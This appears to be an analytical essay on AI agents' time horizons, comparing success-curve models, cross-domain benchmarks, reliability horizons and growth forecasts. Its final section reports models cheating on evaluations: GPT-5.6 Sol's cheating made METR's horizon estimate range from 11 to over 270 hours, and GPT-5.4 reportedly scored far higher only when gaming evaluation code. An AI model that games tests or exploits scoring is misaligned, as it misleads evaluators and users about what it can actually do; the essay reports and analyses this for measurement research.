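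A mixture of abilities can produce the shape of the human curve without any change in how people work. Suppose 30% of people have a half-life of 20 hours and the other 70% have one of 53 minutes. As a group, they would complete half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and 20% of those that take 12 hours, which is close to the curve METR found. This gap between the two groups is very wide, but a smaller one could be enough if differences in task difficulty also flatten the human curve, as they seem to flatten the agents'.

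The many contractors who gave up could also have flattened the curve. If a fixed share of people quit within the first hour, for example, success would drop by the same proportion on two-hour and 12-hour tasks, which would lower the curve without making it fall any faster on long tasks. This would not hold if people were more likely to abandon longer tasks.

The mixture is the best supported of these explanations, because people differ in ability and METR fits a separate curve to each agent. The human curve is therefore weak evidence that people recover from errors better than agents do. Anyone with METR's published data could test the effect of pooling by fitting one curve to the combined results of strong and weak agents. Pooling equal numbers of results from two agents with constant hazards and half-lives of one hour and 12 hours would lower κ from 1 to about 0.78. If pooling real agents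 that differed as much as the contractors gave a κ near 0.37, differences in ability could explain the human curve without assuming that people are better at repair.

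## Whether one law holds across domains and measures of length

Most of the evidence on success curves comes from METR's software tasks or from repetitive exercises such as adding long numbers. The curves have different shapes because the hazard rate falls with length on METR's tasks while it rises on the exercises. To be useful outside these settings, a general law would have to predict the curve's shape for a new kind of work, and someone would have to decide how to measure that work's length.

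### Horizons outside METR's suite

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving software. METR ran almost no new experiments, instead using published scores and estimating, often roughly, how long the tasks take people. One researcher timed himself on 28 questions from a set of maths competition problems. He also assumed that easy, medium and hard programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his own practice for job interviews.

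In early 2025 the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, maths contests and programming. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop software were around 50 times shorter, roughly two years behind, but growing about as fast. Awkward tools may explain part of the gap. Inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in over 75% of a sample of failures on OSWorld, a test of using desktop software. But misclicks would not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read each web page's code. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for the intellectual tasks.

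METR found no domain in which progress over calendar time was clearly slower than exponential. This could be true even if success declined with task length differently in every domain. The study provides much less evidence about that decline.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of the task lengths | Effect of length on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research | Mostly timed professionals | Clear, and similar for weak and strong models |
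| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | One person's rule of thumb | Very strong |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Times given by two experts | Strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | Weak |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | Length of human demonstrations | Assumed to match METR's suite |
| Tesla's driving software | Driving without intervention | Distance and typical speeds | Assumed to follow a constant hazard |

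The last two rows involve assumptions because the published data were too coarse. A single overall score cannot determine both an agent's horizon and the slope of its success curve. When METR had only an overall score, it assumed the average slope from its own suite, at which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

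The assumed slope matters most when an agent does very well or very badly. Suppose an agent passes 90% of a set of 20-minute tasks. With METR's slope, its 50% horizon is about 4 hours 13 minutes. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes.

LiveCodeBench provides a check because its scores are split by difficulty, which let METR directly estimate the slope relating success to task length. The slope was far steeper than in METR's suite. The two would match only if hard puzzles took about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the assumed five times. If the assumed times are right, each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about four, and the 80% horizon is about half the 50% horizon. It would be about a third under a constant hazard, and it is about a fifth in METR's suite. Both a curve fitted to METR's tasks and a constant-hazard model would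 therefore have predicted success on the puzzles badly.

The assumed times may be wrong, and METR is not particularly confident in them. But it suspects that hard puzzles are difficult for reasons that have little to do with how long they take, such as requiring an unusual idea.

Success depends only weakly on length when models answer questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. Long videos might contain more irrelevant footage, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, in which annotators had marked the relevant segments. Each doubling of relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

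METR's explanation is that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would take, since people can skip through a recording. Payment was no better as a measure on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with the price of the job.

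METR excluded a benchmark from the main comparison if, for more than half the models, doubling task length changed the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28. This makes sense for estimating horizons, which mean little if length barely affects success. But the remaining benchmarks agree partly because METR removed those that disagreed.

### Software tasks and document tasks

Aaditya Khanal, Yangyang Tao and Junxiu Zhou wrote 396 new tasks for *Beyond pass@1* so that each kind of work would cover the same range of lengths. There were 33 tasks for each combination of three kinds of work and four ranges of estimated human time. Ten open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

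The table shows the average partial-credit score, which is the weighted share of subtasks an agent completed, under the simpler scaffold.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software but hardly changed in document processing. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A person merging several files has to read them all, but an agent can read each with one command and write the result with another.

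The models also had different strengths. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Mistral Small 3.2 passed 70% of software runs and Llama 3.3 70B passed 12%, but on web research Llama passed 68% and Mistral passed 46%. Ranking the two models by their software results would therefore have given the wrong order for web research.

The second scaffold gave agents a scratchpad for notes, which the software added to every later prompt. The scratchpad never improved the average score on tasks over 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2's from 0.71 to 0.58, while several other models' scores barely changed. This result may be specific to the design, because writing a note used one of a limited number of steps and the growing scratchpad used up a limited token allowance. Agents with more steps and tokens might benefit from notes.

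Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than a geometric law predicts. They assume that 5–30 minute tasks need about twice as many steps as the shortest tasks, and 30–120 minute tasks about four times as many. Under the law, a model that passes a share p of the shortest tasks should then pass p² of the 5–30 minute tasks and p⁴ of the 30–120 minute ones. They give one example for each of the two longer lengths. Qwen3 30B passed 76% of the shortest tasks, which implies 33% at 30–120 minutes, but it passed 22%. Mistral Nemo passed 54% of the shortest tasks, which implies 29% at 5–30 minutes, but it passed 12%.

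The other models do not support the claim. At 30–120 minutes, eight of the ten did better than p⁴ implied. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, passed 63% when p⁴ implied 30%. One of the two exceptions, GLM-4.5 Air, fell short by about two percentage points, well within its margin of error.

The average success rates are 76%, 60%, 51% and 52% from the shortest tasks to the longest. Six of the ten models did better on tasks of over two hours than on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. This looks like METR's falling hazard, where success drops steeply at first and then slowly. If the number of steps grew anywhere near as fast as the time humans take, the longer tasks would have far more than four times as many steps as the shortest ones, and the decline would be much slower than geometric.

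Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed excess of failures to positively correlated errors, reasoning that a confused agent stays confused. But when every step of a task must succeed, such correlation would reduce failures, because clustered errors leave more runs without any.

As supporting evidence, they report that agents failed before finishing even the first subtask more often on longer tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, these early failures rose from 1% of runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Errors that build up over a run are unlikely to explain failures at its beginning. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks start with something harder.

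### Lengthening tasks by adding subtasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. A simple job is still a short task by this definition, even if an agent attempts it 50 times.

For their benchmark, HORIZON, Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several short tasks. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms, collecting more than 3,100 runs. In all four settings, success dropped sharply once a task had more than a certain number of subtasks. That number was very small for websites and larger for databases and operating systems. They concluded that there is no universal breaking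 point.

They give exact figures for the robot arms, at four increasing lengths.

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

The percentages are consistent with only 27 runs at each length, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini's success fell from 93% to 41% on tasks that were only slightly longer. Wang and colleagues say that a small error rate at each step compounds until the agent nearly always fails, but a constant error rate would produce this drop only if the tasks were about 12 times as long.

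The design of the experiment is a better explanation. The model had to write a complete plan before the arms moved, so it never saw the result of an action and could not correct its mistakes. In one failed run, the plan had the right arm pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first. This mistake could arise only in a task with more than one cube, so the model's accuracy on single actions could not have predicted it.

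For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues built the longer tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had passed in an initial run. Some of those passes were probably lucky, so part of the first drop in success might have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length. It would help to compare success on a joined task with success on its parts. If an agent passes each of three parts 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should pass the whole task about 73% of the time. A much lower rate would mean that joining the parts adds difficulty.

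Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort failures into seven categories. Four categories accounted for about 72% of the failures: misreading the environment, misunderstanding instructions, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes. The rest involved limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed closely with those of one person, and more closely than two people's labels agreed with each other.

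They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But their breakdown by domain pools failures from tasks of all lengths, so it cannot show whether the mix of failures changes with length. If it does change, extrapolating from short tasks will be unreliable even within one domain, because the errors that cause most failures on long tasks will be rare on short ones.

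### Capability and consistency

Success rates leave out much of what engineers usually mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into four dimensions, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or behaving the same way when repeating a task
- robustness to rewording, faulty tools and changes in data formats
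- predictability, or knowing when it is likely to fail
- safety, or keeping the harm from failures small.

The researchers tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent repeated every task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions and made tools fail at random. Across these releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

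This is compatible with METR's finding that horizons are growing, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always passes or always fails scores 1. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower consistency for a while. If an agent's chance of passing rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency drops from 0.64 to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when the chance reaches 90%.

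The dimensions also did not improve together. Agents became better at judging their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A theory that gives each agent a single number could not capture this pattern, whatever the shape of its curve.

Rabanser and colleagues did not vary task length, but their discussion of the older field of reliability engineering is relevant to any law that relates reliability to length. Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. This definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, a known mix of demands on the system and fixed limits on where it will operate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have none of these yet, since an agent may encounter any website,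 tool or instruction.

On this view, a hazard rate per hour of human time depends on both the agent and the collection of tasks. A car's breakdown rate similarly depends on the roads, but car makers have a fair idea which roads their customers use.

### Messy tasks and real research

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, but real work is often hard to score. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how such differences affect agents by checking their longer tasks for 16 "messy" properties, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or an unfamiliar situation. With task length held constant, each additional property lowered the agents' average success rate by about eight percentage points.

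Agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and the less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it. But the tasks covered a narrow range, with 3.2 of the messiness properties on average and never more than eight. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

OpenAI's data on its own research tasks come from real work. Its agents' latest success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If those tasks average three and six hours, a constant hazard would predict only 21% on the longer ones. As in METR's suite, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

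A log-logistic curve through these two success rates has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes, much shorter than METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Different models did the two sets of tasks and different people estimated the human times, so the ratio of about five only roughly indicates how far benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in practice.

The writer Ramez Naam drew a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's September chart of these tasks. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), he put the 80% horizon near 15 minutes and saw no growth in it from January to July. This can be consistent with OpenAI's report that success on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, though the two seem to conflict. Log-logistic curves drawn through the March success rates (23% and 13%) and through the later rates give these horizons.

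| Period | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Later figures | 2 hours 20 minutes | 17 minutes |

On these curves, the 50% horizon more than doubles while the 80% horizon hardly moves, because the later curve is shallower. Two points per curve are far too few to establish that pattern. With Weibull curves through the same points, the 80% horizon rises from 3 minutes in March to 10 minutes at the later date.

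The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers may give an agent harder work as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. But if the slope really did change, the single slope that predicted best across models in METR's data would not hold for OpenAI's research.

### Human time, steps or difficulty?

A good measure of task length would be available before the agent runs, mean the same thing in every domain, and explain most of the variation in success. The time a human needs does best on the first criterion, because people can estimate it for almost any job. It also gives different kinds of tasks a common unit. But its relationship with agents' success ranges from very strong on programming puzzles to nearly absent in document processing, and also depends on whose time is measured.

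The number of steps is closer than human time to the mechanisms that might cause failure. Khanal and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the two measures. At the middle of the ranges they give, a document task needs about 6 tool calls, and a software task that takes a human equally long needs about 20. If every call had the same constant risk of failure in both kinds of work, an agent that passed a share s of the software tasks would pass s^0.3 of the document tasks. If human time were the right measure, the two success rates would be equal.

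| Model, on tasks over 30 minutes | Software success | Document success predicted from steps | Actual document success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 92% | 94% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 78% | 93% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 94% | 84% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 77% | 93% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 63% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | 12% | 52% | 41% |
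| Mistral Nemo | 3% | 35% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 20% | 7% |

Predictions from steps are off by 7 percentage points on average, and predictions from human time by 20. Six of the ten step-based predictions are within five points. This is encouraging for a law based on steps, but the test is lenient, since any rule that predicted higher success on documents than on software would have beaten one that predicted equal success. The step counts also cover only tasks of 45 to 60 minutes, not all tasks over 30 minutes. The step-based prediction for Mistral Small 3.2 is off by 25 points because the model did better on software than on documents.

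Steps also have no common size. In Hou and colleagues' exercises, Claude 4 Sonnet could handle far more digits than letters, and one tool call might list a folder while another launches an experiment. Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make the task count as longer. That minimum is practical to count for buying headphones but much less so for research, where nobody knows the shortest route until someone has found the answer.

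Analysts can estimate a task's difficulty from agents' results, as in the item response model. This estimate accounts for whatever human time and number of steps miss, but it cannot predict success on a task that no agent has tried. A single difficulty score also works only if the same tasks are hard for every agent. Mistral Small 3.2 easily beat Llama 3.3 70B on software tasks but lost to it on web research, so no single scale of ability can describe both models.

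Difficulty is still the best variable for a general law, provided that it can be predicted from something other than the agents' results. The prediction would use the time a human needs, the number of necessary steps, the task's messiness and the kind of work, and the law would need a separate measure of an agent's ability for each kind of work. The rule for predicting difficulty from a task's description would then make up most of the law, and the shape of the success curve would matter less.

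Researchers could test such a rule by fitting it to software and web tasks and publishing its predictions for document tasks before running any agent on them. Khanal and colleagues recorded an expected number of tool calls for each of their 396 tasks, which would be enough for a first test.

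## Extrapolating to higher reliability and later models

A company that gives an agent a thousand jobs a day will usually need it to succeed far more than half the time, since even at 99% it would fail ten jobs a day. METR does not report horizons for success rates that high. Estimating them requires extending a fitted curve to tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, where the curves that fit METR's data give different predictions.

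### 99% and 99.9% horizons

The table is for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The log-logistic curve has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 36 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds | 82 seconds |
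| 99.9% | 62 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Beyond 99% reliability, each time failures become ten times rarer, the horizon shrinks by a factor of about 10 under the constant hazard, 23 under the log-logistic and 46 under the Weibull. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take a person a second or two, so the Weibull curve in effect predicts that the agent can't do any of them with 99.9% reliability.

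Hamilton and Ord found an even larger gap between the two-parameter curves. Ord writes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Hamilton writes that the Weibull's 99.9% horizon is 10 times shorter, then that it is 100 times shorter. One of the success rates must be a misprint. He may have meant 99% and 99.9%, or 99.9% and 99.99%.

Hamilton also says that the two curves give nearly equal horizons between 20% and 80% success, which allows a rough check. If a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve agree exactly at 20% and 80%, their horizons differ by a factor of about 4 at 99%, 12 at 99.9% and 35 at 99.99%. These factors favour the second reading of Hamilton's sentence. They also make Ord's factor of 20 at 99% look too large for a typical agent, since even the human κ of 0.37 gives a factor of only 9.

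Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. Hamilton argues that the log-logistic's failure rate falls too quickly as tasks get easier, because even the best systems make some random errors. This reasonable worry also applies to the Weibull, whose failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. If random errors affect tasks of every length, the success curve would have to level off below 100%. For example, if an agent had a constant hazard and an additional 0.5% risk of failing any task, its 99% horizon would be about 5 minutes instead of 10, and it would have no 99.9% horizon at all.

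### How many runs would it take?

If an agent succeeds with probability p, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability pⁿ. For p = 99%, this falls below 5% at 299 runs. About 300 runs without a failure therefore show with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs. If the agent fails once, it needs 473 runs to show 99% reliability and about 4,740 to show 99.9%.

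An agent needs to be considerably more reliable than the standard requires to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually are not. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of the groups would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. In the extreme case where attempts at the same task always had the same result, running 50 tasks six times each would provide only as much evidence as 50 runs, and 50 passes support a reliability of just 94%.

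What should vary between runs depends on the question. A company that wants an agent to process invoices needs to test it on 300 different invoices, since 300 attempts at the same invoice would mostly measure the agent's consistency. METR would need many different kinds of task.

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and time accurately. Its current evaluations use roughly 1,000 runs per model and take at least one to two weeks, including checks for faulty tasks and cheating. Confirming 99.9% reliability at a single task length would take three times as many runs.

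Choosing between the curves would be about as demanding. On one-minute tasks, the agent in the table would fail 1.3% of the time under the Weibull and 0.8% under the log-logistic. Distinguishing those rates at 5% significance and 80% power would take roughly 3,000 independent tasks. Hamilton thought a comparison at failure rates near 0.01% would need more than 10,000 tasks.

### How fast horizons have grown

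In January 2026, METR published several doubling times for the 50% horizon. They differ mainly in which models they include. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which METR gave for only some of the estimates.

| Release dates of the models | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using original values for models before 2023 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
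| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster in the later periods under both suites. But the new suite also shortened the doubling time measured over the same period, because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR's March 2026 correction would lengthen the fastest doubling time only slightly, from 89 days to about 92 if it cut the horizon at the end of the period by 20% and left the one at the start unchanged.

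Estimates for short periods can be unstable because they depend on only a few models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for the first part of 2025 and 185 days for 2024. He had seen a reasonable case for much faster progress, which might have produced an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

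METR's estimate of the doubling time could also be wrong if it gave harder tasks to more skilled people when measuring how long humans take. The recorded times for the hardest tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. This would make the newest models' horizons too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this, but their other checks changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

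A steady doubling time would not necessarily mean steady improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might plateau again on longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty barely rose between 40 and 400 hours, for example, a small improvement could raise an agent's horizon tenfold. If difficulty rose steeply, the same improvement would raise the horizon much less. Results on tasks of up to 30 hours cannot show how difficulty changes on longer ones.

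They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's horizons, more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its suite better than it measures the task length an agent can handle.

### Will the 99% horizon grow as fast?

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This would be true if progress only stretched the success curve along the task-length axis. For example, if a new agent succeeded at tasks of any length as often as the old one did at tasks half as long, the horizon at every reliability level would double.

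Ord's observation that κ has changed little as models improved supports this, because Weibull curves with the same κ differ only by such a stretch. Dividing the hazard rate by the same factor at every length also stretches a Weibull curve, and when κ is below 1, horizons grow by a larger factor than the hazard rate falls. With a κ of 0.6, halving the hazard rate multiplies every horizon by 3.2, compared with 2 under a constant hazard rate.

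This does not work for every curve. If an agent had the log-logistic curve in the first table and its hazard halved at every length, its 50% horizon would become 4.5 times as long but its 99% horizon only 2.6 times as long. A fixed risk of failing any task, however short, would be a more serious obstacle. If that risk were 0.5%, the agent would never reach 99.9% reliability, no matter how far its hazard on long tasks fell.

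The next table assumes that progress stretches the curve. It shows how long it would take to get from a 12-hour 50% horizon to a 12-hour 99% horizon at METR's Time Horizon 1.1 doubling times.

| Doubling time | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.3 years | 4.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 131 days | 2.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 89 days | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |

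The doubling time affects the estimate more than the curve does, but both are uncertain, and together they give a range of 1.5 to 5.5 years. All of the figures assume a constant growth rate. Allowing for a change in that rate would require some idea of why horizons grow.

### Why do horizons grow?

A 2026 essay on LessWrong proposes a partial mechanism. It treats each task as a set of subtasks drawn at random from a large pool, and uses the time a human needs for the task as a rough measure of how many subtasks it has. If a fraction h of the subtasks in the pool are beyond the agent's ability, it completes a task of n subtasks with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. This is the constant-hazard formula, but here failures come from subtasks the agent can't do, which longer tasks are more likely to include.

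As with a constant error rate, the 50% horizon doubles whenever a small h halves. The essay's author guesses that h falls because agents train on more examples relevant to the subtasks, and developers have increased training data roughly exponentially. If D is the quantity of relevant data and h is proportional to D^(−a), the horizon is proportional to D^a. Horizons then grow exponentially when data does.

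This would be more useful than a trend over time because it predicts what happens when the supply of data changes. Suppose horizons grow eightfold a year, doubling every four months, while relevant data grow tenfold. The exponent a is then about 0.9. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, horizons would double every 6.6 months. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, doubling would take nearly two years.

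The author had such a slowdown in mind. Developers can generate practice data for programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but this takes computing power. The author estimated that computing power for this purpose was growing perhaps tenfold a year, that growth could slow to about fourfold a year as soon as 2026, and that it might eventually only keep pace with hardware improvements. A related argument is that progress has been rapid since 2024 because of reinforcement learning, which began as a small share of developers' spending, and that this share could rise quickly for a while but not indefinitely.

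The essay's author was not confident about the exact numbers. The theory lacks a measurement of relevant data, so the exponent can be adjusted to fit almost any trend. The theory also does not explain why the same model does better when it reasons for longer, though the author suggests that extra reasoning helps with subtasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

One commenter asked whether agents always fail the same subtasks or sometimes fail any of them. If they always failed the same ones, repeated attempts at a task would always have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that results agreed in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, which is more than one would expect from independent runs, but the other 17% were mixed. The agreement would also occur if tasks simply differed in difficulty, so it doesn't specifically support the theory.

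Another commenter pointed to the falling hazard in METR's data, which contradicts the simple formula. To explain it, the author suggested that longer tasks may contain more repetition or allow more ways to succeed, and that every task may have a fixed difficulty, such as understanding the instructions, that does not grow with its length. These explanations are plausible, and each would require a different correction to the formula.

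A third commenter suggested that the horizon should depend on a ratio between the failure rates of agents and people. If so, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially as agents approached human reliability on subtasks, and become infinite when they reached it. The essay's theory instead predicts slower growth once data become scarce. METR's published horizons can't show which prediction is right, because the Time Horizon 1.1 suite doesn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

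AI could also speed up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation by METR, which found that Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI.

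Not everyone agrees on what caused the acceleration. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The index measures capability rather than task length, but if a similar acceleration occurred in time horizons, a forecast based on a fixed doubling time would be too low.

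### Forecasting horizons before METR measures them

The simplest forecast starts from an earlier model and applies a doubling time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the newer suite. Six months of growth at METR's three doubling times would give 6.8, 9.4 or 14.9 hours in early February 2026. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) records METR's first estimates for two models released on 5 February: 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

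The 89-day doubling time therefore predicted Opus 4.6 very well, but partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three months earlier with a horizon of 320 minutes, and extrapolating from it with the same doubling time gives only about 9 hours for Opus 4.6. The trend describes the best models at each date, so it doesn't predict how a particular new model will do. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

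A forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to do better by using other benchmarks. The forecaster started with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests using item response theory. The forecaster added four benchmarks, estimated the relationship between the index and METR's horizons from eight models released in 2025, and then applied it to the new models' published scores. The fitted relationship closely matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, but both were among the models used to estimate it.

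For Opus 4.6, the calculation produced a much longer horizon than the forecaster's Twitter followers expected, largely because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had published their most flattering results, and used judgement to adjust the estimates.

| Model | Followers' average | Forecaster's final guess | METR's first estimate |
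|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | 14.5 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | 6.5 h |

The final guess correctly ranked Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.3-Codex but greatly underestimated the gap between them. On 20 February, the day METR published its estimates, the forecaster added scores from Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro and recalculated. The new scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier, so Opus 4.6 gained less of an advantage from it, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead, which made the ranking wrong.

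The forecasts may have been better than they look. METR later corrected Opus 4.6's horizon to 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that includes both forecasts. Lee quotes a Twitter post by METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." This noise also makes successful forecasts unimpressive. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend, but its interval of 75 to 350 minutes was consistent with several trends.

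Forecasters have continued to use the ECI. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so an error of three points would change the predicted horizon by about 50%. He estimates that the real 80% horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI on its own research work and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that this method gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

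Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but those comparisons test whether a horizon on METR's tasks applies to research inside a company, not whether the ECI can predict METR's results. Company research is messier, and experts there may complete familiar tasks up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. A forecast could therefore be accurate for the benchmark but useless to a research manager.

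### What counts as a failure?

Cheating made it impossible to give a single useful horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard them | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not reported |

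All three rows are based on the same attempts by the same model, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The estimate in the first row is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's.

Discarding attempts in which the model cheated left METR without results for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The standard method counts such attempts as failures, so it measures how often the agent completes tasks within the rules, which is usually what a customer needs. It is a less reliable measure of what the agent could do if it followed the rules, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

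METR used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That was a sensible way to assess the model, but the judgment can't independently test the trend because it relied on it. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so an evaluator might change the measured horizon by forbidding a shortcut more clearly.

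A milder case may have occurred earlier in the year. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (2026) that GPT-5.4 has a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The publisher labels the article as AI-generated, so these figures warrant more caution than METR's own.

Even rare cheating would matter at high reliability. If an agent broke the rules in 2% of runs at every task length, it would have no 99% horizon under METR's standard scoring. Making it better at long tasks would not help unless it also cheated less.

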